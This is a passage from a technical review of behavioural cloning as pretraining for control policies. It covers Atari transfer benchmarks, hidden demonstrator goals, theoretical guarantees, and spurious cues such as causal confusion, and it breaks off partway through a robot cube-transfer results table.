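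Kim and colleagues support this with attention maps made with Eigen-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that dominate an encoder's features. In *Space Invaders*, a familiar game, the maps for BC and offline Q-learning centre on the player's ship, while the map for ATC does not. The maps for *Assault*, a similar game, show the same contrast. They argue that this knowledge is useless in *Surround*, a dissimilar game about avoiding trails.

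The scores only partly support this. After cloning, BC scored 759 on *Assault* and ATC scored 623, as the maps suggest. But on *Surround* they were almost level, at −9.11 and −9.05, where random play scores −9.98 and the expert −7.81. BC beat ATC on *Surround* in four of the six cases formed by the main experiment and its five variations. BC's advantage on *Assault* also vanished when the head learned from rewards. BC then scored 371, while the random encoder scored 608, more than any pretrained encoder. Each map also shows only one sampled screen.

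The division into task-agnostic and task-specific objectives also fits the table poorly. Image contrast and masked reconstruction are both task-agnostic, yet BC beats them in every column. Masked reconstruction may score lower partly because some Atari objects are only one or two pixels across, so masking can hide them completely. Kim and colleagues found that masked methods did worse on games with small objects and better on games with large ones. Inverse dynamics is task-specific, yet it nearly ties for first place on dissimilar games. Forward dynamics, which predicts how the game unfolds, scores lower than BC on both groups of new games.

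All three video methods beat BC on dissimilar games: ATC, a variant of it called R3M (0.483), and a masked method that reconstructs later frames (0.496). Inverse dynamics also beats BC, perhaps because it can identify the action from the next observation without inferring the demonstrator's goal. Training length may also have contributed. Kim and colleagues stopped inverse dynamics after 30 passes through the data but trained BC for the full 100, which gave BC's encoder more time to specialise.

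They also adapted the networks to alternative modes of 21 of the familiar games, with small changes to colours or shapes. Reward-based pretraining performed best, as it had on the unmodified games, so changes of that size did not expose any weakness in task-specific features.

### Which games decide the dissimilar score

Five games is a small sample for an interquartile mean. Three runs per game give 15 scores, and the calculation discards the three lowest and three highest. The table applies the normalisation to each game's published average.

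| Game | BC | ATC | Inverse dynamics | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Othello* | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| *Basic Math* | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| *Surround* | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| *Human Cannonball* | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| *Klax* | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

For BC and ATC, *Othello* is always at the top and *Klax* at the bottom, so both drop out. Averaging the other three games reproduces the published scores:

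$$\text{BC: } \frac{0.753 + 0.402 + 0.164}{3} = 0.440, \qquad \text{ATC: } \frac{0.794 + 0.428 + 0.387}{3} = 0.537.$$

Neither omitted game would have been useful for comparing the encoders on this scale. In *Othello*, every encoder, including the random one, finished with a score near 0, while the expert averaged −2. In *Klax*, the expert scored 2,125 and the best of the adapted networks scored 67. BC beat ATC at *Klax*, 41 points to 13, even though the game involves matching colours and all the networks received greyscale images.

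ATC's average is 0.097 higher than BC's, and about three quarters of that gap comes from *Human Cannonball*. Without that game, ATC averages 0.611 and BC 0.577. ATC scored highest of the eleven methods on *Human Cannonball*, with 2.81 points, and BC came second with 1.81. ATC's result is unusual for a video method, as the other two scored slightly less than random play. Inverse dynamics beat ATC on the other four games and trails it overall only because of *Human Cannonball*.

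The two versions of offline Q-learning have the same objective but use different losses, and their scores on dissimilar games also differ by 0.097. A gap of that size therefore does not necessarily reflect a difference between learning from actions and learning from video.

The confidence intervals are not enough to establish the ranking. Kim and colleagues calculate them by resampling the three runs within each game, and Agarwal and colleagues found that such intervals are too narrow with three runs. The resampling also keeps the games fixed, so the intervals cannot show whether the ranking would be the same for five other unfamiliar games. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the interquartile mean is most useful for collections like Atari, where some games are almost trivial and others almost impossible. Trimming one game of each kind was reasonable here, but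 it left a comparison based on three games.

Researchers could test more games without repeating the pretraining, because dojeon-ai's *Atari Pre-training Benchmark (Atari-PB)*, the project's code repository, links to the data and pretrained networks from the main experiment. They would need expert recordings for the additional games and would have to train new heads on them.

### Adaptation by reinforcement learning

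When the head learned from rewards, the rankings changed.

| Pretraining objective | Familiar | Similar | Dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline Q-learning (CQL-M) | 0.194 | 0.176 | 0.073 |
| Forward dynamics (SPR) | 0.159 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| Behavioural cloning (BC) | 0.148 | 0.126 | 0.074 |
| Inverse dynamics (IDM) | 0.108 | 0.134 | 0.160 |
| Temporal contrast (ATC) | 0.069 | 0.133 | 0.077 |
| None (random encoder) | 0.045 | 0.078 | 0.007 |

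On dissimilar games, ATC no longer outperforms BC, and inverse dynamics scores highest. On similar games, BC falls from first to eighth out of eleven methods, and offline Q-learning ranks first. This contradicts the advice to use demonstrations for similar tasks, at least when adaptation relies on rewards.

The theory of state abstraction would predict the change on similar games, because Rainbow has to estimate values and coarse BC features may not support that. But the same problem should have hurt BC on familiar games, where it came fourth and scored more than twice as high as ATC.

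These scores are all low, so the differences between them deserve less weight than the differences after cloning. No method reached a fifth of the reference agent's level on any group of games in 50,000 steps. BC and ATC both did slightly worse than random play on *Basic Math*.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless report that how well an encoder adapts through cloning predicts how well it adapts through RL, with correlations of 0.85 on familiar games, 0.61 on similar ones and 0.63 on dissimilar ones. Much of the correlation on dissimilar games comes from the random encoder, which does badly with both methods. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.65 with that encoder and 0.37 without it. For dissimilar games, a good result after cloning is therefore a fairly weak guide to which pretrained encoder will work best with RL.

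### Data quality, data quantity and network size

Kim and colleagues also varied the pretraining data and the network for four of the objectives, and they always used cloning for adaptation. The "suboptimal" data comes from the first two checkpoints of DQN's training, the "expert" data comes from the ninth and tenth, and the main dataset mixes all ten. Each set has 10 million transitions. Even the expert data comes from the first fifth of the agent's training.

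| Pretraining setting | Similar: BC | Similar: ATC | Dissimilar: BC | Dissimilar: ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.231 | 0.164 | 0.440 | 0.537 |
| Suboptimal data | 0.242 | 0.143 | 0.406 | 0.480 |
| Expert data | 0.226 | 0.134 | 0.330 | 0.492 |
| 1 million transitions | 0.164 | 0.124 | 0.427 | 0.582 |
| 100 million transitions | 0.244 | 0.135 | 0.382 | 0.509 |
| Smaller network | 0.166 | 0.159 | 0.479 | 0.611 |

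In all six settings, BC beats ATC on similar games and loses to it on dissimilar ones. This consistency makes it less likely that ATC's lead on dissimilar games in the main experiment was due to chance. But all six settings use the same new games, so they are not independent tests of transfer. ATC does better on *Basic Math* in every setting and on *Human Cannonball* in five, while BC usually does better on *Surround* and *Klax*. The evidence that BC does worse than ATC on new mechanics therefore comes mainly from the first two games.

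BC's score on familiar games rose with better demonstrations, from 0.183 with suboptimal data to 0.214 with mixed data and 0.238 with expert data. On dissimilar games, mixed data worked best, and switching to expert data lowered the score by a quarter. This drop appears on all three games that count towards the mean, which is more games than ATC's lead in the main experiment rests on.

Kim and colleagues suggest that expert recordings show fewer unusual situations because good play is repetitive. But less varied screens probably explain only part of the loss. ATC and image contrast trained on the same screens without using the actions, and switching from mixed to expert data lowered their scores by only 8% and 1%. BC lost 25%, and offline Q-learning (CQL-D) lost 21%. We would expect this if the variety of behaviour also matters, because when a demonstrator does fewer different things, BC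 can predict the actions while representing less of the scene.

Increasing the dataset from 1 million to 100 million transitions more than doubled BC's score on familiar games, from 0.141 to 0.309. On similar games, nearly all the gain came from the first tenfold increase. On dissimilar games, BC scored lowest with the largest of the three datasets. The extra transitions came from the same 50 games, so this experiment did not test the effect of a wider range of games. Training also made only 10 passes over the largest dataset, instead of 100. ATC's score on dissimilar games also declined, falling at each step, while CQL-D's rose.

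The smaller network has 18 layers instead of 50 and half as many channels. With all four objectives, it did worse than ResNet-50 on familiar and similar games and better on dissimilar ones. Even the random encoder scored higher on dissimilar games with the smaller network (0.113, up from 0.052), so specialisation during pretraining cannot be the only reason ResNet-50 did worse on them.

These experiments also indicate how much freezing the encoder hurts performance. Kim and colleagues trained every weight of the small network from scratch on each game's 50,000 expert frames. It scored 0.251 on familiar games, well above the best frozen encoder at 0.184, and 0.156 on similar games, about the same as BC and ATC. With ResNet-50, they report that the frozen video-trained encoders did slightly better than training from scratch. With this much new data, a network can therefore learn much of what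 it needs without pretraining, and whatever a frozen encoder has dropped may be fairly easy to relearn.

### Later tests in games

BC looks much worse in the closest later test on Atari. *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) pretrained models on 15 games, with 10 million transitions per game, then adapted them to five held-out games using 5,000 expert transitions per game, or about four episodes of play. The scores are interquartile means relative to DQN.

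| Method | Five held-out games |
|---|---|
| JOWA, which predicts future screens, rewards and action values | 0.647 |
| FICC, pretrained on video without actions | 0.575 |
| Two versions of Decision Transformer | 0.380 and 0.377 |
| Scaled offline Q-learning | 0.355 |
| BC | 0.205 |
| JOWA without pretraining | 0.181 |

BC comes last among the pretrained methods and barely beats a network with no pretraining. That network is a JOWA model with ten times as many training steps on the new game, so it is not a matched control.

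The result is weak evidence that cloned features are too specialised, because a specialised network should do well on the games it trained on. BC was also the weakest of the compared methods on the 15 pretraining games, with 0.329 of the human reference score against 0.789 for JOWA. The low scores may instead reflect the mixed quality of the demonstrations, since BC copies good and bad play alike. Decision Transformer, which also takes reward information as input, transferred far better.

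The methods differ in more than their objectives. JOWA plans ahead while it plays, and without planning its score on the pretraining games falls from 0.789 to 0.508. Cheng and colleagues chose their 20 games to preserve the range of difficulty in Atari. They did not separate similar held-out games from dissimilar ones, so their test cannot show whether BC's disadvantage grows as games become less like the pretraining games.

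A larger study of modern games does show such a gradient. *NitroGen* (2026) trained a policy to imitate players across many games, using gameplay videos in which an on-screen gamepad shows the buttons pressed. To test transfer, it left one game out of pretraining and then fine-tuned the policy on a limited amount of data from that game. On a 3D action role-playing game, pretraining improved performance by 52% on combat tasks, 25% on navigation and only 5% on tasks specific to that game.

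These figures resemble the benefit that Atari-PB found for BC on similar games, because many games involve fighting and navigation. They do not show that another objective would have done better on the game-specific tasks, since they compare pretraining with no pretraining. The gain on those tasks could be small because cloning did not learn the features they need, or equally because it did learn them but the limited fine-tuning data did not reveal the right actions.

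## When the demonstrator's goal is not recorded

An Atari screen shows which game the player is playing, and the game largely determines the player's goal. Many other datasets contain no such clue. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) points out that when a car approaches a crossroads, the camera image cannot show whether the driver should turn left, turn right or go straight on. The driver knows which way to go, but the recording contains only the images and the steering.

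The missing goal is a latent context. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) describes it as a variable that the expert observes and the imitator does not, and that stays constant within each demonstration. If $c$ is the context and $\pi_c$ is the policy of a demonstrator with that goal, BC can learn only the mixture

$$P(a \mid o) = \sum_c P(c \mid o)\,\pi_c(a \mid o).$$

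The demonstrator's unrecorded goal, $c$, is a confounder because it influences both the states the demonstrator visits and the actions they take. The encoder only needs to keep information that predicts the mixture of actions across goals, which can be much less than any single demonstrator used.

### Two groups of experts who cancel out

Suppose the state is a number $s$, the network observes it directly, and the next state is $s' = s + a$. Half the experts want to double the number, so they take $a = s$. The other half want to reach zero, so they take $a = -s$. The dataset does not record each expert's goal. From $s = 3$, half the demonstrations go to 6 and half go to 0.

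With squared error, the best prediction is the average action:

$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid s] = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}(-s) = 0.$$

BC therefore predicts 0 in every state, and an encoder with a constant output achieves the lowest possible loss. If that encoder is then frozen, a new head trained only on the doubling experts can only output the same action in every state.

An inverse dynamics model also takes the next state as input, so it can recover the action as $a = s' - s$ without the goal. Its encoder must represent every state differently. If it gave states 3 and 5 the same representation, the model would predict the same action for the step from 3 to 0 as for the step from 5 to 0, although the actions are −3 and −5.

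BC fails completely here only because the two groups' actions average to zero. If three quarters of the experts output $s$ and the rest output $-s$, the average action would be $s/2$. The cloned policy would imitate neither group, but its encoder would have to distinguish every state. A new head could then recover either behaviour by multiplying the old output by 2 or −2.

### The rotation argument

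Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a more general version with any number of dimensions. They assume that a true encoder $\phi$ turns each observation into a low-dimensional state without losing information, and that the dynamics are linear in that state:

$$\phi(o') = A\phi(o) + Ba + \varepsilon,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. For the case against BC, they remove the noise and give the state and the action the same number of dimensions, $k$. Every state is a vector of length 1, and all directions are equally common. The context $c$ is a random rotation, independent of the state, and the expert applies it to the state, so $a = c\,\phi(o)$. The argument then takes four steps:

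1. Fix an observation. Its state $\phi(o)$ is some vector of length 1.
2. Across all the experts, the action is that vector after a random rotation, so it is equally likely to point in any direction.
3. The same holds for every other observation, which gives
$$P(a \mid o) = \int P(c)\,\delta[a = c\,\phi(o)]\,dc = \eta_k,$$
where $\delta$ puts all the probability on the expert's action and $\eta_k$ is a constant, 1 divided by the surface area of the sphere.
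4. The best BC policy therefore ignores the observation, and an encoder that maps every image to zero is optimal.

More data or a larger head would not help, because the argument holds for unlimited data and any policy. In the terms used earlier, $I(a;o) = 0$, as with random play, even though what each expert sees completely determines that expert's action.

Rearranging the dynamics shows why an inverse model escapes:

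$$a = B^{+}\big(\phi(o') - A\phi(o) - \varepsilon\big),$$

where $B^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $B$. The action is a linear function of the two sets of features, plus noise. Least-squares regression can therefore recover the encoder, up to a linear transformation, if the network can represent it and $B^{+}$ does not magnify the noise too much. This works cleanly when the state is no larger than the action. With a larger state, the formula uses only $B^{+}\phi$ and $B^{+}A\phi$, or at most $2k$ numbers per observation, so a one-step inverse model can still omit part of the state, as it omitted the falling fruit in the catching game.

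The result for BC also depends on the experts' rotations being spread evenly over all directions. In two dimensions, if the rotations covered only 90 degrees either way, the average action would be about $0.64\,\phi(o)$, and the encoder would have to keep the state. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call their example extreme, and their experiments are less so. In one, a controller moves a point across a plane towards a hidden goal. At the right-hand edge, every goal lies to the left, so the point's position still helps predict the action.

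### Experiments with hidden goals

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the argument on six simulated datasets. They divided Meta-World, a collection of 50 robot manipulation tasks, into pretraining and test tasks in two ways.

| Dataset | Hidden context | Can the image reveal it? | Is the test task new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | Goal position | No | No |
| Pick and place | Where to put the block | No | No |
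| Kitchen | Sequence of four subtasks | No | Yes |
| Door | Open, close, lock or unlock | Yes | Yes |
| Meta-World, ML45 split | Which task | Yes | Yes |
| Meta-World, R3M split | Which task | Yes | Yes |

The researchers used the same small convolutional encoder, which outputs 64 numbers, for every method they pretrained on these datasets. They then froze it and trained a new head on 1 to 20 demonstrations of the test task. As a baseline, they trained an encoder and policy from scratch on the same demonstrations, randomly cropping the images to reduce overfitting.

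Averaged over the datasets, inverse dynamics was the only pretraining method that consistently beat training from scratch, and its lead was largest with the fewest demonstrations. Its advantage varied by dataset. It was clear on point mass and slight on pick and place. On the kitchen dataset, inverse dynamics was the only pretrained encoder that roughly matched training from scratch. On the door and Meta-World tasks, most methods performed similarly and none was much better than the baseline.

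Behavioural cloning did much worse than inverse dynamics on the three datasets with fully hidden goals. The gap largely closed on the datasets where the image could reveal the goal, as expected from the confounding argument. But every test task in those datasets was new and pretraining barely helped, so the gap could have closed because neither encoder transferred well.

A second experiment makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. The researchers added other demonstrations of the test tasks to the pretraining sets for the door, kitchen and Meta-World. Inverse dynamics still did best, matching a policy that received the simulator's true state, and BC now beat training from scratch. The other pretraining methods gained little. In three of these four datasets the image can reveal the task, so BC features were useful when the goals were mostly visible and the pretraining data covered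 the test task.

BC's features also held more information than the confounding argument might suggest. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained small networks to predict the simulator's state, such as the positions of the gripper and objects, from each encoder's features. Inverse dynamics and BC gave the lowest errors. BC features were also the hardest to predict from the other encoders' features, which suggests they contained information the other encoders had dropped or made hard to extract. Both results count against the premise that trained networks drop whatever the loss does not require. But the simulator's state describes only the robot and a few objects or goals, most of which matter to some demonstrator, so the test provides little evidence about objects that no demonstration involves.

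In *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a hidden goal in a 10-by-10 maze where the goal moved from one demonstration to the next. BC without the goal never predicted every action correctly, even after training on every possible transition. An inverse model without the goal did predict every action correctly when a perfect video model that knew the goal supplied the next state. BC with the goal also reached perfect accuracy, but it needed more data than the inverse model. The inverse model can work out the move from the difference between two positions using a simple linear rule, whereas BC must know the route through the maze to choose the move.

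That advantage depends on simple dynamics. In 16 Procgen video games, Morin and colleagues found that policies trained on an inverse model's labels had a larger advantage over BC when only the player's input moved the character than when gravity, momentum or moving platforms also moved it. These tests compare policies, so they support the confounding account but do not measure how well the features transfer.

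### Giving the network the goal

The direct remedy is to add the goal to the network's input. In the *Physical AI* survey, Gao and colleagues write the standard BC loss with $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)$ in place of $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, where $h$ is the history of observations and $g$ is the task. In the example with two groups, let $g = 1$ for the experts who double the number and $g = -1$ for the others. The action is then $a = g\,s$, so the encoder has to keep $s$. The goal can come from a label, an instruction, an image of the desired result or the history itself, and each has its own weakness.

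Someone has to supply labels and instructions, and the network may not use them. *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019) reports that when engineers simply join a driving command to the camera input, the network often ignores the command at test time. One remedy is to give each command its own final layers.

*APT* (2026) explains why a network might ignore an instruction $\ell$ that it could guess from the image $v$:

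$$0 \le H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

If the image leaves only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the instruction, ignoring the instruction raises the lowest achievable loss by at most 0.1 bits per action. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gives the example of an image of a drawer, which already suggests that the instruction is to open or close it. *LangForce* (2026) derives the same limit. The missing instruction does little harm to the features during pretraining, because the image supplies the goal, but it causes problems later when a user asks for something else in a familiar scene. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that robot models encoded their instructions but used them only when the scene left the goal unclear.

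The last frame of a demonstration can serve as a goal image, so nobody has to write a label. The network then predicts an action from a current and a later observation, much like a multi-step inverse model. But an outcome does not always identify the right action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Telling the learner to get the prize adds nothing, because every demonstration already ends that way and the learner still does not know which box to open.

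If the context stays constant, a policy can sometimes infer it from earlier steps. In the two-dimensional rotation example, one earlier observation and action are enough to identify the expert's rotation. The encoder has to represent the state to use that information, so adding history to the input can fix the features it learns.

When the demonstrator's goal is not recorded, conditioning the policy on its history does not reliably repair its behaviour, because a deployed policy's history contains its own actions. Suppose a prize is hidden in one of two boxes, and the expert in the demonstrations knows which one and always picks it. The learner doesn't know, so it first picks a box at random. Since the expert's choice always revealed the prize, the learner then becomes certain that its own choice was right, although the correct probability is still one half until the box opens. Ortega and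 colleagues call this self-delusion.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested a longer version with five levers, one of them correct, and noisy feedback after each pull. In some settings, the cloned policy chose a lever at random and kept pulling it, so it was right only a fifth of the time even after 2,000 steps. The authors trace the fault to how the policy updates its belief about the context:

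$$p_{\text{BC}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c)\,p(s_1)\prod_{i<t} \pi_E(a_i \mid c, s_i)\,T(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c).$$

With the factor $\pi_E$, each past action counts as evidence of what the expert knew. This is correct for a demonstration, but when the policy chose the actions itself, the factor has to be removed to get the correct belief. Learners that practise in the environment, as in DAgger, matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information, while BC did so only for some combinations of feedback noise and expert error. Swamy and colleagues found that cloned policies did worse in continuous control tasks when they were given the history.

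### Guarantees for shared features

BC pretraining can provably help when the dataset records which demonstrations belong to the same task. In *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2020) train one encoder with a separate linear head for each task. The task label can be an arbitrary number because it only selects a head. In the example with two groups, one head learns $a = s$ and the other learns $a = -s$ from the same feature, so the opposing actions no longer cancel.

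The theorem assumes that the experts are deterministic and that a single encoder, with a suitable linear head for each task, can give every expert's action a probability of at least $1 - \gamma$, with $\gamma < 1/2$. The pretraining tasks and the new task must be independent draws from the same distribution. With high probability, the average extra cost on a new task is then at most

$$H^2\,(2\gamma + \epsilon_{\text{gen}}),$$

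where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\epsilon_{\text{gen}}$ shrinks with more tasks and more data per task. For a finite set $\Phi$ of candidate encoders and $K$ possible actions, the data needed from the new task grows with $K$. Training from scratch needs data that grows with whichever is larger, $K$ or $\log|\Phi|$. With 18 actions and $\log|\Phi| = 1{,}800$, pretraining would cut the requirement by a factor of about 100 if the constants were similar. But this compares two upper bounds, so it does not guarantee a saving of that size.

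Arora and colleagues do not need a separate condition on task diversity, because they average over new tasks from the same distribution. For the same reason, the theorem promises nothing about any particular task. Chan, Pereida and Bergstra (2023), in *A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning*, add a condition that connects the pretraining tasks to one chosen target. For every candidate encoder $\phi'$, it requires

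$$d_{\text{target}}(\phi') \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\,d_{\text{source}}(\phi').$$

Here $d_{\text{source}}$ is the average extra loss on the pretraining tasks from using $\phi'$ instead of the true encoder, and $d_{\text{target}}$ is the largest such loss on the target task over all possible heads for the true encoder. A larger $\sigma$ means more useful diversity. If $\sigma$ halves, it takes four times as many pretraining examples to keep the part of the bound that depends on their number the same.

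The grid with two blocks violates this condition. If every pretraining task is to walk to the red block, the encoder with four outputs loses nothing on those tasks but does badly on the blue one, so no positive $\sigma$ satisfies the condition. Labels solve the problem of mixed goals, but they don't make the encoder keep information needed only for a goal absent from pretraining. Chan and colleagues also say that researchers still lack a practical way to measure diversity before training. For linear systems, *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) similarly finds that a shared low-dimensional representation reduces tracking error on the target if the demonstrations are diverse enough.

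Small experiments are consistent with the theory. Arora and colleagues trained a simulated swimmer to move at different target velocities. With only two or four pretraining experts, training from scratch could eventually outperform using the frozen features, because more data for the new task could not fix a poor encoder. With more experts, the features improved and also helped an RL agent learn from rewards, sometimes by a large margin. Chan and colleagues tested pretraining in four simulated environments. It beat BC from scratch in the two more complex ones and performed about the same in the two simpler ones.

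### When a multimodal action model helps

A multimodal action model, such as a diffusion policy, can keep left and right turns at the crossroads as separate options instead of averaging them, but the passenger still cannot choose between them.

Standard robot benchmarks seldom test whether a policy can keep different strategies separate. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow-based policies with squared-error regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures. Regression did about as well except on a few tasks that require high precision. Pan and colleagues also averaged 64 actions sampled from each flow policy, which should ruin performance if the samples represent different strategies. Success fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on a block-pushing task and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a difficult tool-hanging task. In *Understanding Multimodality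 in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) also found little multimodality in standard simulated benchmarks.

When demonstrators really behave differently, the model has to preserve the differences. Datres and colleagues prove that if a policy uses a hidden code for the chosen action, the code must carry at least $\log K$ nats to reproduce $K$ equally likely strategies without error. If the training penalty on the code is too strong, the policy merges the strategies. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that diffusion policies also often concentrate on a single strategy for each observation, and attributes this to how researchers construct the training data.

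A multimodal loss improves the features only as far as different observations lead to different mixtures of actions. In the example with two groups, the mixture at 3 is {3, −3} and the mixture at 5 is {5, −5}, so the encoder can no longer merge those states. But the mixture at −3 is also {3, −3}, so the encoder can still drop the sign. If it does, a new head for the doubling task could not recover which way to move. In the rotation example, even a perfect multimodal model does not improve the features, because every observation has the same distribution of actions.

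## Cues that predict the action without causing it

A policy can fail on a new task even when its encoder keeps all the information the task needs, because the policy also relies on a spurious cue. A spurious cue is a part of the observation that helps predict the demonstrator's action in the recordings but does not influence it. Predictions based on the cue go wrong when its link to the action changes, which can happen in a new scene, in a new task, or as soon as the cloned policy replaces the demonstrator.

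### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake only when the light is on. A second network learns from the same images with the dashboard hidden. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well.

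Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes five times for 20 frames each, and a brake light visible in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is right on 99% of frames. It is wrong only on the first frame of each braking period, when the light is still off, and on the first frame afterwards, when the light is still on. But when a network that has learned this rule drives the car, its own actions control the light. The light is off at the start, so the network never brakes and the light never turns on. A network that looked for pedestrians and misjudged 3% of frames would drive far better, despite its higher error rate on the recording.

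The light predicts braking because both have the same cause. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden confounder that affects both the brake and the light. To find out whether the light itself matters, someone could switch it on regardless of the brake and watch the driver. Statisticians write this intervention as $do(\cdot)$. In the example,

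$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.95, \qquad P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.10.$$

The second figure is the share of all frames in which the driver brakes, because the driver ignores the light. BC learns from the first kind of probability, but a policy that chooses its own actions needs the second.

### More input, lower loss and worse behaviour

Adding an input $x$ cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because $H(a \mid o, x) \le H(a \mid o)$. But once the policy is running, its own actions produce $x$, so the relationship between $x$ and the action $a$ in the demonstrations may no longer hold.

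De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of such a cue by adding the previous action to the input in two simple control tasks and three Atari games, where it appeared as a small digit on the screen. They used the same demonstrations and network design with and without the extra input. The policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as those without it, or never caught up. In *Pong*, the network given the digit had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but scored worse in play.

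Past observations can introduce the same problem even when no one adds a cue. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving test by Wang and colleagues in *Grand Theft Auto V*, where one policy also received the car's past trajectory.

| Input | Validation perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past trajectory | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without past trajectory | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

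The policy with the history predicted held-out actions better and drove worse on all three measures, though the spread in interventions and collisions is wide. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, because the policy repeats its previous action instead of responding to the scene.

Newer policies can have the opposite problem of using the past too little. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025), Torne, Tang and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the one before, using either expert demonstrations or a policy's own runs. Policies trained by regression were more predictable than the experts, as the copycat account suggests. Diffusion policies were far less predictable, which means they were not using the past enough. Training the diffusion policies to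 predict past actions as well as future ones raised their success rates. However, *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that this objective did not always help, and that some of the benefit came from freezing an encoder trained on short histories.

A related failure can occur when a small network learns to correct a larger robot model. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on the difference between a human operator's action and the model's, $a_h - a_b$. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the correction raised success from 57.5% to 95%. When the network also received $a_b$ as an input, success fell to 40%, lower than with no correction.

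Guo and colleagues prove that with $a_b$ as an input, learning the correction is equivalent to cloning the operator's whole action, $a_h$, however much data there is. The network can copy $-a_b$ from its input, but must still learn $a_h$ from a few corrections. The theorem does not fully explain the drop, because the same equivalence holds without the extra input if $a_b$ is a fixed function of the images and robot state that the network already receives. One possible reason for the drop is that a small network can copy an input far more easily than it can reconstruct the larger model's action.

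### Why complete features can still mislead

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, divide the observation into factors $u$ that influence the action, such as the target's position and the instruction, and factors $v$ that do not, such as the camera angle. The correct action depends only on $u$. A policy can still learn to use $v$ if the two are related in the training data:

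$$p_{\text{train}}(u, v) \ne p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v).$$

If each camera angle in the demonstrations always appears with the same target, a policy that uses the camera angle has the same training loss as one that uses the target. The encoder may represent both, but the loss does not determine which one the policy uses, and neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first.

The effect of such a cue on a new task depends on which part of the network transfers. If the whole policy transfers, it will continue to brake in response to the light. A new head on a frozen encoder can learn to ignore the light, but only if the new demonstrations include enough moments when the light and the right action disagree. A few drives in the same car include hardly any such moments. A richer encoder would not solve this, and might give the head more cues to rely on.

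### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues remove spurious cues by experiment. They train one network while randomly switching its inputs on and off, which produces a policy for each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ inputs. They then look for the best subset, either by running the policies and comparing their total rewards or by asking the expert what to do in states where the policies disagree. In the two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the true causes. In *Pong* and *UpNDown*, the policy found through trial runs did as well as one that never saw the digit. Expert queries did not work in the Atari games.

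The method requires a separate input for each factor. For game screens, de Haan and colleagues compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat. When they mixed the inputs in one control task so that each number combined causes with the cue, the reward after the search fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs, and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, choose which inputs to mask by varying the starting state, so they need neither an expert nor a reward. But they also assume separated inputs, and they tested the method on only two simple control systems.

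### The cube-transfer test

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, applied the search to a simulated two-armed robot. The right arm has to pick up a red cube and pass it to the left. The red cube starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre square, and during training six other cubes always sit in the same places. The main test removes those six cubes and changes nothing else.

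The baseline is the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a policy that predicts a sequence of actions at once. Causal-ACT adds a mask that switches individual image features on or off. Chen and colleagues train it with random masks, then use the rewards from trial runs to choose one fixed mask. The table gives success rates over three training seeds with 50 attempts each.

| Policy and training scenes | Test scene | Touched | Lifted | Transferred |
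|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, six fixed cubes | Six fixed cubes | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| ACT, six fixed cubes | No extra cubes | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
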